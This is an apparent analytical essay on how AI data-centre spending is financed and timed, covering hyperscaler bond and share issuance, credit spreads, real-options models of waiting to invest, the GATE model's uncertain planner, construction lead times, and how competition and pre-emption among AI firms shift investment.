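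Hyperscalers used to pay for nearly everything themselves. They issued less than $50 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, then about $108 billion in 2025 and $277 billion in 2026 up to 11 November, according to figures from the rating agency Fitch in *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German summary of the bond market. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) also puts the 2025 total above $100 billion. Other counts for 2026 exceed $370 billion because they cover different markets. Morgan Stanley had expected corporate bonds to supply only about $200 billion of the funding for 2025 to 2028. By Fitch's count, the companies issued nearly twice that in less than two years, though some of that money will have gone to other uses.

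The companies began borrowing before they ran short of cash. Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds in November 2025 and more than $30 billion in February 2026, according to Mint's *Alphabet's AI Push*. Its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) did not turn negative until the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at three of the four largest spenders.

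| | Free cash flow | Money raised or planned in 2026 | Share price after the late-October results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, −$9.1 billion in the third | About $80 billion in bonds; $84.75 billion in shares | Down almost 13% |
| Amazon | −$42.4 billion over twelve months | About $99 billion in bonds | Down about 7% |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter | $25 billion and €9 billion in bonds in November; up to $95 billion in shares | Down 6% |
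| Microsoft | Positive | $25 billion in bonds in November | Up about 4% |

The bond totals for Alphabet and Amazon come from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Matt Brill manages bond portfolios at Invesco that may hold these companies' debt. He writes that Microsoft issued no debt in 2026, but the table includes a Microsoft bond from that November, so his totals may stop before then.

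Alphabet's cash shortage is smaller than its fundraising suggests. Its third-quarter figures imply operating cash flow of about $42 billion, enough to pay for more than four-fifths of its capital expenditure. Alphabet (2026) presented its share sale in June, originally $80 billion, as a way to expand AI infrastructure, but Verdict reports that about $30 billion of it will go toward taxes on employees' share awards. Alphabet would otherwise have paid those taxes from cash that it can now spend on chips.

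Meta's $95 billion is even less certain. Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026) splits it into $35 billion of shares offered in October and a programme of up to $60 billion whose terms Meta had not settled. In its launch notice, Meta priced the common stock at $22.5 billion, which leaves about $12.5 billion for preferred shares. It is selling the common stock through forward contracts, in which the company normally delivers shares and collects the cash later. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were interested in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares. Meta has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, ten times the cash and securities it held in September.

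Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in one day, its worst ever. The drop can't be attributed only to investors objecting to AI spending, because Alphabet also missed its revenue and profit forecasts and its search business slowed. Microsoft's shares rose even though it spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, because its cloud revenue grew faster.

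The fall also made little difference to Alphabet's budget. After a 13 per cent drop, a company has to issue about 15 per cent more shares to raise the same amount. Alphabet was worth nearly $4 trillion before the results, so raising the whole $84.75 billion would have diluted existing owners by about 2.2 per cent before the fall and about 2.5 per cent after it. A fall like this limits spending mainly by frightening managers who care about the share price.

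### Whether finance has begun to limit spending

If the financing constraint were binding, borrowing would cost more, bond or share issues would fail, and companies would cut their plans. By early December 2026, borrowing costs had clearly risen, but mostly for weaker borrowers. A Reuters analysis carried by CNA compares spreads, the extra yield that bonds pay over safe government debt, on 110 bonds due between 2029 and 2033.

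| Borrower | Median rise in spread over three months (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chip makers | 0.30 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 5.57 |

A data centre's tenant matters to lenders as much as the building does. Spreads rose by 0.61 points for a company that leases a data centre to Amazon, and by 2.90 points for one that leases to CoreWeave. Lenders also seem more worried about the distant future than about the next few years. A Meta bond issued in November and due in 2056 paid 2.2 points over government bonds, about 0.9 more than a similar one in April.

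A rise of this size hardly matters to an owner of chips. The user cost of capital is the return an asset must earn to cover its depreciation and the required return on the money invested in it. With depreciation at 30 per cent, raising the required return from 6 to 6.9 per cent increases the user cost from 36 to 36.9 per cent, or by a fortieth. The same rise increases the user cost of buildings and power lines by a larger proportion because they depreciate more slowly. Paying CoreWeave's 17.5 per cent instead of the rate on its secured loan would raise the user cost of chips by more than a quarter, but CoreWeave plans to avoid unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027.

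The amount lenders will provide may limit borrowing more tightly than its price. Maureen O'Connor, who runs high-grade bond sales at Wells Fargo, said that investors begin to resist single bond issues above about $25 billion. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debt Binge Hits a Wall*, advisers also suggest that companies sell bonds no more than twice a year. Five hyperscalers following both rules could raise $250 billion a year. Fitch expects them to issue about $280 billion in 2027, so they are close to this rough limit. They can exceed it with bonds in other currencies and with off-balance-sheet deals such as Hyperion, and O'Connor expects more of the latter.

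The large companies could still find buyers for their bonds in November. *Oracle-Anleihen und Alphabet-Anleihe* (2026), another German market summary, reports that investors placed orders for over €17 billion of a €6 billion Alphabet issue. Oracle sold $10 billion of bonds the same day, but had to pay between 7 and 8.65 per cent interest. Its shares fell almost 9 per cent, partly because it also planned to sell $10 billion of stock.

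None of the four largest spenders had cut its plans either. Alphabet expected to increase capital expenditure significantly in 2027, Amazon kept its 2026 figure at about $220 billion, and Meta raised the bottom of its range to $135 billion. Microsoft spent less than analysts had predicted, which it said was partly because other firms delivered capacity late. Supply still limited the strongest companies more than money did, but finance had begun to limit builders that depend on a single project or a weak tenant.

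Brill expects hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. He is reassured by their earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, which have grown by a total of $323 billion since the end of 2024, while their debts have risen by $365 billion. Leaving out depreciation is a serious omission for companies buying so many chips.

His forecast allows a rough estimate of what would happen if the hyperscalers could raise no new money. Analysts expect the five companies to spend over $1 trillion in 2027, up from $772 billion in 2026. Without the $200 billion, they would have to cut the 2027 figure by about a fifth, to slightly more than they spent in 2026. Losing outside finance would therefore stop most of the growth in their spending but not reverse it, as long as they could still refinance the debts falling due. Anthropic, OpenAI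 and CoreWeave have no advertising business to fall back on and would have to cut much more.

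## The value of waiting when returns are uncertain

A company that can finance a data centre may do better to wait. Suppose the data centre costs $100 billion. In a year the company will know whether demand for AI has boomed, making the data centre worth $180 billion, or disappointed, making it worth $60 billion. The two outcomes are equally likely, and interest is small enough to ignore. Building today gains $20 billion on average, so the project passes the ordinary present-value test. But if the company waits a year and builds only if demand has boomed, it gains $80 billion half the time, or $40 billion on average.

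The extra $20 billion is the option value of waiting, which comes from avoiding an even chance of losing $40 billion. Waiting also forgoes the data centre's first year of earnings, so the company should build now if those would be more than $20 billion. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that an investor should start an irreversible project only when delay would cost more than the value of the information gained by waiting.

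The argument for waiting depends on the investment being irreversible. A company that could sell an unwanted data centre for what it cost would lose nothing by building early. Investment in AI hardware is partly reversible, because the owner can rent the hardware out. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which xAI had built for itself, and part of Colossus 2. xAI found a tenant because demand was strong. If demand for AI fell everywhere, as a cautious investor fears, every owner would need a tenant at once.

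### The investment threshold

In practice, news arrives all the time. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, study a project whose value, V, moves randomly around a trend. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, treats the same problem at length. If the cost, I, is fixed and the investor can never recover it, the investor should wait until:

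**V / I = β / (β − 1)**

(This β has nothing to do with the discount rate that has the same letter in GATE.)

The formula comes from a trade-off. The investor picks a value, C, at which to invest. A higher C brings a larger profit, C − I, but V takes longer to reach it and may never do so. McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper uses a result from probability theory: a dollar that the investor will receive when V first reaches C is worth (V/C)^β today. The opportunity to invest is therefore worth:

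**(C − I) × (V / C)^β**

The best C makes this as large as possible, and a little calculus gives the threshold above. For example, suppose a project costs $100 billion and is currently worth $100 billion, with β equal to 2. The opportunity is worth $22 billion today if the investor waits until the project is worth $150 billion, $25 billion if the investor waits for $200 billion, and $22 billion if the investor waits for $300 billion. The best threshold is twice the cost, and the opportunity is worth $25 billion even though building today would earn nothing.

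A high β means that the investor loses a lot by holding out for a higher value. It depends on three numbers:

**β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )**

Here r is the interest rate and σ is volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V. δ is the payout rate, the fraction of V that the investor loses by waiting a year.

With r and δ both at 4 per cent, the terms in r − δ disappear. If volatility is 20 per cent, σ² is 0.04, the square root is 1.5 and β is 2, so the threshold is 2.0. This volatility isn't extreme, since McDonald and Siegel give about the same figure for the American stock market. At 40 per cent volatility, β falls to 1.37 and the threshold rises to 3.7. Raising the payout rate δ from 4 to 30 per cent at that volatility increases β to 4.36 and lowers the threshold to 1.3. The table gives other combinations, all with the interest rate r at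 4 per cent.

| Payout lost by waiting (a year) | Threshold at 20% volatility | Threshold at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 4% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Volatility raises the threshold because an investor who waits can benefit from a large rise in V and avoid the loss from a large fall by not building. Firms seem to behave roughly this way. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996), which studies a panel of American manufacturers, finds that they invest less when uncertainty is higher, as theories of irreversible investment predict.

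The basic formula assumes that the opportunity never expires. McDonald and Siegel's working paper also covers projects that could suddenly become worthless, for instance because someone else launches a cheaper or more sophisticated product. This risk gives an investor less reason to wait for a better moment, and it has the same effect on the threshold as a higher interest rate. With a 10 per cent chance each year that the opportunity disappears, the 3.7 threshold in the table falls to about 2.1.

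### What waiting costs an AI company

For AI, the payout rate matters a great deal and is hard to estimate. Suppose a cluster costs $10 billion and is worth $13 billion, and its value has a volatility of 40 per cent. If a year's delay only postpones the cluster's income, the company loses a year's interest, so the payout rate is 4 per cent and the company should wait until the cluster is worth $37 billion. But if customers would leave for good during that year, and the delay would therefore cost nearly $4 billion, the payout rate is 30 per cent and the company should build now.

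Fast-growing revenue moves AI companies towards the second of these cases. OpenAI's revenue run rate grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). A developer without enough compute can't serve that demand, and may permanently lose customers who build their software around a competitor's model. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were about to spend nearly $700 billion in a year. Companies could therefore earn revenue from new chips as soon as they switched them on.

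But growth favours waiting if a company that invests later would still share in it. In McDonald and Siegel's model, faster expected growth in V raises the threshold for investing. If the cluster's value would grow by 2 per cent a year whether or not the company had started, waiting would cost 2 per cent a year instead of 4, and the threshold would rise from 3.7 to 6.7. So a forecast that AI will be worth trillions of dollars in 2035 is a reason to own data centres in 2035, but the company should build them now only if waiting would lose it enough income or customers before then.

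Falling chip prices also favour delay. The working paper gives a version of the threshold for projects whose cost changes over time. If clusters get cheaper at the rate GATE initially assumes for compute (0.275 a year in logarithms), the threshold rises from 1.3 to 1.7.

Anthropic's experience offers evidence both for and against waiting to buy compute. Amodei, its chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", meaning taking too much risk. Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating how fast demand for compute would grow. The Colossus lease supports Kim's argument, since it may cost more per year than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium. But Axios cites a Bloomberg report that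 OpenAI's heavy spending reduced demand for its shares. Anthropic's revenue also more than tripled in the quarter before the lease, so its caution seems to have led to an expensive lease and perhaps some lost sales without losing the company its place in the market.

### How GATE's planner deals with doubt

GATE's default planner has perfect foresight, so it has no reason to wait for information. An optional add-on removes that foresight. The user gives the planner several automation curves, each relating the size of the largest training run to the share of tasks AI can do, and assigns each a probability. The curves are identical at first, but then one continues to full automation while the others flatten out at lower shares.

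The planner learns which curve is right by training larger models. Suppose it starts with a 25 per cent probability each that automation will stall at 20 per cent of tasks or at 50 per cent, and a 50 per cent probability that it will reach full automation. Once a training run takes automation past 20 per cent, the planner rules out the lowest curve, and the probability of stalling at 50 per cent rises to one-third and that of full automation to two-thirds. If automation passes 50 per cent, the planner becomes certain of full automation.

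At each point, the planner chooses the spending that maximises:

**expected welfare = sum over all curves of (probability of the curve × welfare if it is right)**

Welfare is the same discounted sum of household well-being as in the default model, but the planner also allows for what it will learn later. It keeps a separate plan for each set of curves that could still be right, so it can cut spending if automation stalls.

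Potlogea and Ho gave the planner an even chance that automation would stall at 30 per cent of tasks. They also set GATE's R&D wedge, which represents research benefits that an investor doesn't capture, to 10, so the planner counts each dollar of research spending as ten cents. Together the two changes cut initial AI investment from 24 per cent of GWP to about 15 per cent, or from $25 trillion to roughly $16 trillion.

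Nearly all of the cut comes from the uncertainty, because the wedge alone hardly changes the first year's investment. One reason is that research in GATE responds weakly to spending. Under the model's research equation, counting only a tenth of the spending lowers expected efficiency growth by 28 per cent.

Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with both changes and a third that prevents workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. The simulated world economy still grew by 12 per cent a year once AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak.

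### Why doubt cuts the planner's spending so little

The planner in Potlogea and Ho's test holds back no more than this, despite an even chance that automation stalls, because a stall is only a mild disappointment. AI would still do 30 per cent of all tasks, which could raise output by about 80 per cent. People would also be poorer than under full automation, so the planner gives more weight to each extra dollar they consume.

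The planner is also certain about the first 30 per cent of automation, because both curves include it, and is uncertain only about what happens afterwards. Investment that helps AI reach the 30 per cent mark is therefore as safe as it is in the default model.

The planner would learn nothing by waiting to train larger models because, according to *GATE*, its beliefs depend on the largest model it has trained so far. To find out which of the two curves is right, it needs a training run of roughly 10^32 effective FLOP, about two million times the largest run at the start of 2025 (or less if it uses more inference instead). The add-on therefore lacks McDonald and Siegel's reason for delay. The planner spends less only because the average payoff is lower and because it dislikes risk.

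The cut is even smaller when measured in chips, because expanding quickly drives up their price steeply. Suppose chips take half of the AI budget with or without uncertainty. By GATE's formula for chip prices, cutting the chip budget by three-eighths reduces the number of new chips by only about an eighth, since most of the saving comes from paying a lower premium. The price of the last chip falls by about 30 per cent, so the planner values an extra chip about 30 per cent less. That is a believable response when full automation has become half as likely but the first 30 per cent of automation is still certain.

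The test also leaves out most of what real investors worry about. The planner knows when automation will begin, and it doesn't face late chip deliveries or the late revenue that worried Amodei. A harder test would include a curve on which automation stalls just after the threshold, so trillions of dollars of early investment might earn almost nothing.

In every simulation, the true curve leads to full automation. GATE's developers chose this because they wanted to study the transition to AI that can do all human work. The published results therefore describe a doubtful planner in a world where full automation does happen. They can't show how much money the planner would have wasted if automation had stalled.

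The 15 per cent is still far above actual spending. Epoch AI expects global capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of GWP. Uncertainty could explain much more of this difference than the add-on suggests, but only if the early returns are uncertain as well as the final ones.

### Investing in tenfold steps

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued in its essay on lead times that real investors would not scale up all at once as GATE's planner does. The hardware for the second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousandfold expansion would cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in smaller steps, such as tenfold, and check the returns from each step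 before paying for the next. A tenfold step costs about 1 per cent as much as a thousandfold one, so investors would have far less at stake if the returns were disappointing.

Waiting to see returns takes longer as projects grow. A company can't see what a cluster will earn until it has built the cluster, trained a model on it and sold the model to customers. The essay estimates how long it takes to overcome the main obstacle at each scale.

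| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

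The essay concludes from these figures that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the lead time by about a year. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times delay this to around 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5-fold a year.

At 2.2-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. A developer that finishes each tenfold step before starting the next therefore loses little time as long as each step takes less than three years. Very large data centres take close to that long to build. If a step requires a new chip plant and takes four and a half years, the developer can grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

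The essay's central estimate is a judgement, and it isn't entirely consistent. Its main forecast uses an extra year per tenfold increase, but its caveats discuss whether the extra time might be four months instead of eight. It also gives reasons the delay could be shorter: investors might learn to predict revenue from tests of a model's abilities, companies could apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for faster construction. The forecast is for a developer's total stock of compute, and Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers devoted more of their chips to training.

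So far, growth has sped up. The next table combines the essay's starting assumption with later estimates listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* and *AI scaling*.

| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute spending, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 2.2-fold |
| OpenAI's compute spending, November 2026 estimate | 3-fold |
| Anthropic's compute spending, November 2026 estimate | 4-fold |
| Computing power of the largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
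| Computing power of all AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

The last two rows measure computing power, which grows faster than spending because chips improve. The spending figures alone show that the slowdown hadn't started by late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

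One year of data can't refute a forecast for 2035, especially since most of the predicted delay comes at larger scales. But it shows that developers can avoid some of the lead time by renting. OpenAI and Anthropic still had a small share of the world's AI compute, so they could expand into capacity that other companies had started building years earlier. By leasing Colossus 1, Anthropic got about 300,000 H100 equivalents without waiting for anyone to build a new site. As the two companies' share grows, the time it takes to build chip plants should matter more.

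Investors also didn't have to wait to see whether one cluster paid off before funding the next, because revenue from existing models was growing while new sites were under construction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, even though the largest developers are planning projects that cost far more than their current profits.

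There is a hint of longer lead times at single sites. One post in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's short posts, predicts that no data centre will greatly exceed Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but that the record will return to its earlier trend by early 2028. This looks like a pause between large projects.

Theory gives some reason to expect such pauses. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model a research race in which investors see the results of their spending only after a delay. The investors alternate between investing less and less and not investing at all, but the breaks disappear if the delay is short enough. If AI projects keep getting longer, spending could therefore become uneven before it slows overall.

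### Reasons to build before the answer is known

The $100 billion data centre example assumed that news about demand would arrive whether or not the company built anything. That assumption is reasonable for interest rates, chip prices and the general popularity of AI, but wrong for whether a much larger model could do a new kind of work, because somebody has to train the model to find out.

This can reverse the effect of uncertainty. Crouzet and Eberly, in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, a preliminary paper, consider a firm that knows what a finished project will be worth but not what it will cost to finish. The firm can stop at any time. If the expected cost changes only while the firm is working on the project, and there is no discounting, the firm should go ahead whenever:

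**expected remaining cost < (1 + σ²/2) × value of the finished project**

Here σ measures uncertainty about the cost. When σ is 40 per cent, the firm should start even if it expects the project to cost up to 8 per cent more than it will be worth, because it can abandon the project if the cost rises and finish it if the cost falls. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the firm more willing to start. But if the cost changes whether or not the firm invests, as with the price of steel, greater uncertainty makes the firm wait.

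Crouzet and Eberly offer this as one explanation of why American firms keep up their research spending in recessions, when uncertainty is usually high. In quarterly data for the private sector, research spending has a correlation of 0.45 with the business cycle, compared with 0.73 for equipment and buildings. This fits their model but is weak evidence for it, because earlier work attributes the steadiness of research spending to the cost of changing research budgets quickly.

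AI spending includes both kinds. Experiments and training runs are research, while data centres that serve customers are closer to ordinary equipment. A company that is unsure what larger models can do therefore has a reason to train one, but if it is unsure about demand, it has a reason to delay building the capacity to serve customers. It could also let a rival pay for the experiment and learn from the result, though the rival might win customers first.

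Experiments are especially valuable when they cost little compared with the project they might lead to. Suppose a $100 billion project has a one-in-five chance of being worth $300 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. Building it straight away loses $40 billion on average. If a $5 billion experiment would reveal which case is true, running it first and building only after a success gains $35 billion on average (a fifth of the $200 billion profit, minus $5 billion). An investor who thinks transformative AI is unlikely can therefore have good reason to fund research towards it while refusing to pay for the data centres it would need.

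Long construction times are another reason to start early. A company that could build instantly could wait for demand to rise before investing, but if building takes three years, a company that waits misses the first three years of a boom. A company that has already started can sell into the boom, and if demand is weak, it can limit its losses by leaving the project unfinished or unused. Greater uncertainty makes the possible boom larger without increasing those losses by as much. In 1996, Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that, for this reason, uncertainty can lead companies to invest sooner.

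Later work limits when this argument applies. In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) reworked Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that it could be solved exactly. Uncertainty always discourages investment when construction times are short. With long construction times, rising uncertainty first encourages investment and then discourages it, and the range of uncertainty over which it encourages investment widens as construction takes longer.

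*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* lets the firm choose both when to invest and how large a plant to build. With a long construction time and plausible parameter values, uncertainty makes the firm invest slightly earlier but build a smaller plant. This result favors starting modest projects early and gives little support to investment on the scale of GATE's $25 trillion.

A company also doesn't have to commit all the money when construction begins. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* models projects whose owners can adjust their spending during construction as they learn more, and criticises ordinary present-value calculations for treating the pattern of spending as fixed. This approach suits AI data centres well because land, power and buildings take years, whereas chips take about six months to buy. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for 60 per cent of the total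 cost of owning a one-gigawatt site. A company can therefore start the slow work early and put off buying servers, its largest purchase, until the site is nearly ready. Anthropic gave up much of this flexibility by signing long infrastructure contracts that it mostly can't cancel.

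## A social planner compared with competing firms

The option to wait is worth most to a company that has a market to itself. If a rival can build first, a company that waits may lose its customers, so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. GATE's planner has no rivals. The planner's investment path can predict what a market will spend only if separate firms, each pursuing its own profit, would make the same choices.

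### When a market makes the planner's choices

The first welfare theorem, a standard result in economics, gives conditions under which a competitive market is efficient. Four conditions must hold for a market to follow GATE's path. Markets must be complete, meaning people can trade claims on any date and outcome. For example, a laboratory could sell a claim today that pays only if AI does half of all work in 2035. There must be no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a deal. No firm may be large enough to move prices. Investors must share correct beliefs, to match the perfect foresight of GATE's default planner.

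Under these conditions, firms and households acting separately reach the planner's solution. Firms buy chips until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover depreciation and the interest rate, and households save until the interest rate satisfies the Ramsey rule. Together, these choices satisfy the planner's condition for an extra dollar of chips.

GATE's developers chose a planner partly to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". In his review for Epoch AI, Golub adds that the planner's path could match the market's even for research if markets for intellectual property rewarded research fully. AI research has no such market, because engineers take what they know to new employers and laboratories learn from one another's published work.

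Nobody sells the 2035 claim either, so developers have to raise money through ordinary debt and shares, and the risk of bankruptcy makes them build less than the planner would. Mistaken beliefs can raise or lower spending. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) suggests that private investors naturally put too little into AI, because so much of the benefit goes to others, and that the American stock-market bubble may be offsetting this. If the two did cancel out, it would be by coincidence, because the size of a bubble doesn't depend on how much of the benefit goes to others.

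### Benefits the investor doesn't collect

Research spillovers are the best-known reason why firms invest too little. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. An inventor can charge for a product that uses the idea, but can't charge every later researcher who builds on it. For example, an algorithm might cost a laboratory $1 billion to develop and save it $800 million, then save each of its four rivals $300 million once they had copied it. The algorithm would be worth $2 billion in total, but the laboratory would lose $200 million by developing it.

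Customers also keep part of the value. If a data centre costs $40 billion and does work worth $100 billion to customers who pay $30 billion for it, the planner would build it and a company wouldn't. Price competition makes this worse because it lowers the share of the value that developers keep. Spillovers mainly affect research, since a chip works only for whoever controls it, but value passed on to customers reduces the incentive to invest in both research and chips.

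A firm with market power may hold back capacity to keep its price up. Suppose computing power costs $20 a unit to supply, and customers will pay $100 for the first unit and a dollar less for each additional unit. Perfectly competitive firms would supply 80 units at $20 each. A monopolist would supply 40 at $60. Two identical firms that each choose how much to supply would together supply about 53 at about $47.

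Concentration can also have the opposite effect. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI developers and renewable energy, a dominant developer has stronger reasons to expand its computing power when profits are highly concentrated, and competition weakens those reasons. The two results are compatible because a monopolist has a reason to ration the capacity that serves customers but also collects more of the reward from a better model. Market power is therefore more likely to reduce spending on data centres than on research.

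Expected taxes and regulation also discourage investment, and a tax on unusually high profits discourages it more than you would expect from its rate. The $100 billion project with a one-in-five chance of yielding $600 billion after a year is worth about $114 billion today. If investors expect the government to take a fifth of the proceeds after a success and share none of the loss after a failure, the project is worth about $91 billion to them and they won't fund it. The planner would still fund it, because the tax only moves money from investors to the government.

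### Taking customers from a rival

A firm can also overestimate the benefit of an investment to society. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) applies the business-stealing effect, from Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 growth model, to AI. A firm that launches a better product counts all the profit it will earn, while a planner would subtract the profit lost by the firm it displaces.

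Suppose an established AI model earns $20 billion a year. A rival can spend $15 billion developing a model that is 10 per cent better, then win all the customers and earn $22 billion in the year before another firm overtakes it. The rival's profit, ignoring running costs, is $7 billion. The world gains only $2 billion a year, but that gain is permanent if later models build on the improvement. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a permanent gain of $2 billion a year is worth $20 billion, so the research is worth its cost. At 20 per cent, the gain is worth $10 billion, so the rival has spent too much from society's point of view.

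Charles Jones and John Williams weighed such effects against each other in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000). Their growth model includes spillovers, value passed on to customers, displaced rivals and duplicated research. With realistic numbers, the market usually does too little research. The exceptions occur when duplication is heavy and the interest rate is high.

AI could be one of those exceptions. Several laboratories train similar models at the same time, and the Ramsey rule implies interest rates above 30 per cent if consumption grows as fast as output does in GATE's boom. Jones and Williams studied ordinary research in a slowly growing economy, so their usual result is weak evidence that AI laboratories do too little research.

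### A race between two firms

Two firms are competing for a market that will yield profits of $300 billion, before the cost of building clusters. Each can build a small cluster for $50 billion or a large one for $100 billion. If they build the same size, they split the market. If they build different sizes, the firm with the large cluster takes 80 per cent. The table shows one firm's profit after paying for its cluster.

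| Billions of dollars | Rival builds small | Rival builds large |
|---|---|---|
| Firm builds small | 100 | 10 |
| Firm builds large | 140 | 50 |

Building large is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, so both build large and make $50 billion each. If both had built small, they would have made $100 billion each. Together they spend an extra $100 billion, which changes neither the size of the market nor their shares of it.

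Whether that is too much for society depends on how much customers gain beyond what they pay. If the larger clusters give them better or earlier services and that gain is $40 billion, the race wastes $60 billion. If the gain is $150 billion, the race benefits society, because it pushes the firms into an investment they would otherwise have been too cautious to make.

*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes the AI boom as a trap of this kind, in which falling behind threatens a firm's existence while overinvesting only costs it money. Goswami's argument explains why the firms all spend at once, but the example shows that concluding they spend too much also requires an estimate of the customers' gain.

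A simple model of contests shows how the waste grows with the number of firms. Each firm's share of the prize equals its share of total spending. For a firm with share s, another dollar raises that share by (1 − s) divided by total spending, so the firm keeps adding dollars until the prize times that increase is worth one dollar. With n equal firms, s is 1/n, and so:

**total spending = prize × (n − 1) / n**

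Two firms competing for $300 billion spend a total of $150 billion, and five spend a total of $240 billion. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that competition to invent something first can produce too much research, much of it duplicated.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the AI boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. Using figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, it estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, and about three times where demand is less elastic. Overinvestment is greater there because extra capacity attracts little new business when customers barely respond to lower prices, so firms mostly take revenue from one another. Racing to commit early with borrowed money also makes a bust more likely. Fortune (2026), reporting on the BIS's annual report, adds that the firms behave this way because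 they expect only a handful of winners.

If the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI capital, overinvestment by the BIS model's factor of 1.5 means that the efficient amount is around $670 billion, a third less. GATE's planner would spend $25 trillion, or 25 times current spending. Competition explains little of the difference between the two models, which comes mainly from how much AI is worth in each and how soon. If GATE's value for full automation is right, the race between firms moves investment slightly closer to the efficient level.

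Competition also reduces the profits that pay for investment. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which studies a related kind of spending, describes one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Rivalry makes the firms spend more on safety, generally more than is best for the industry or the market as a whole, but it also lowers their profits and so their ability to invest. When the provider spends more on safety, all the firms benefit and cut their own spending. If there are enough firms, the provider may spend so much that they spend nothing.

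### Building before the rival does

In the contest, the firms choose only how much to spend. In practice they also choose when to spend it, and a rival can destroy the option to wait. The investor in the previous section had a project that cost $100 billion and was worth $100 billion. The opportunity to invest was worth $25 billion if the investor planned to wait until the project was worth $200 billion.

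Suppose a second firm can build the same project and whoever builds first takes the whole market. If one firm plans to wait for $200 billion, the other will build at $199 billion. The first will then plan to build at $198 billion, and so on down to $100 billion, where building earns nothing, so the $25 billion disappears. This process is called pre-emption.

Pre-emption can make firms build much earlier. Suppose a project's value grows steadily at 10 per cent a year and its investors require a return of 20 per cent. A lone firm would wait until the value was twice the cost. With the threat of pre-emption, a firm would build once the value equalled the cost, about seven years earlier.

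Firms have less reason to race to build early if coming second is worth something. If the second firm can expect $10 billion from a smaller share or a later project, neither firm will build until being first is also worth $10 billion, which happens when the project's value reaches about $110 billion. In *Option Exercise Games* (2002), Steven Grenadier showed that the value of waiting shrinks quickly as the number of competitors grows. In *Strategic Capacity Investment Under Uncertainty* (2015), Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort let firms choose how big a plant to build as well as when to build it, and found that the first to build may choose a bigger plant to delay its rival's entry.

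Uncertainty should therefore restrain competing AI companies less than a company with no competitors. But the argument depends on early builders keeping the market, and so far they haven't clearly kept it. Anthropic had to rent compute late and at a high price, but kept its place in the market. If latecomers can catch up by renting, the seven-year effect is far too large for AI.

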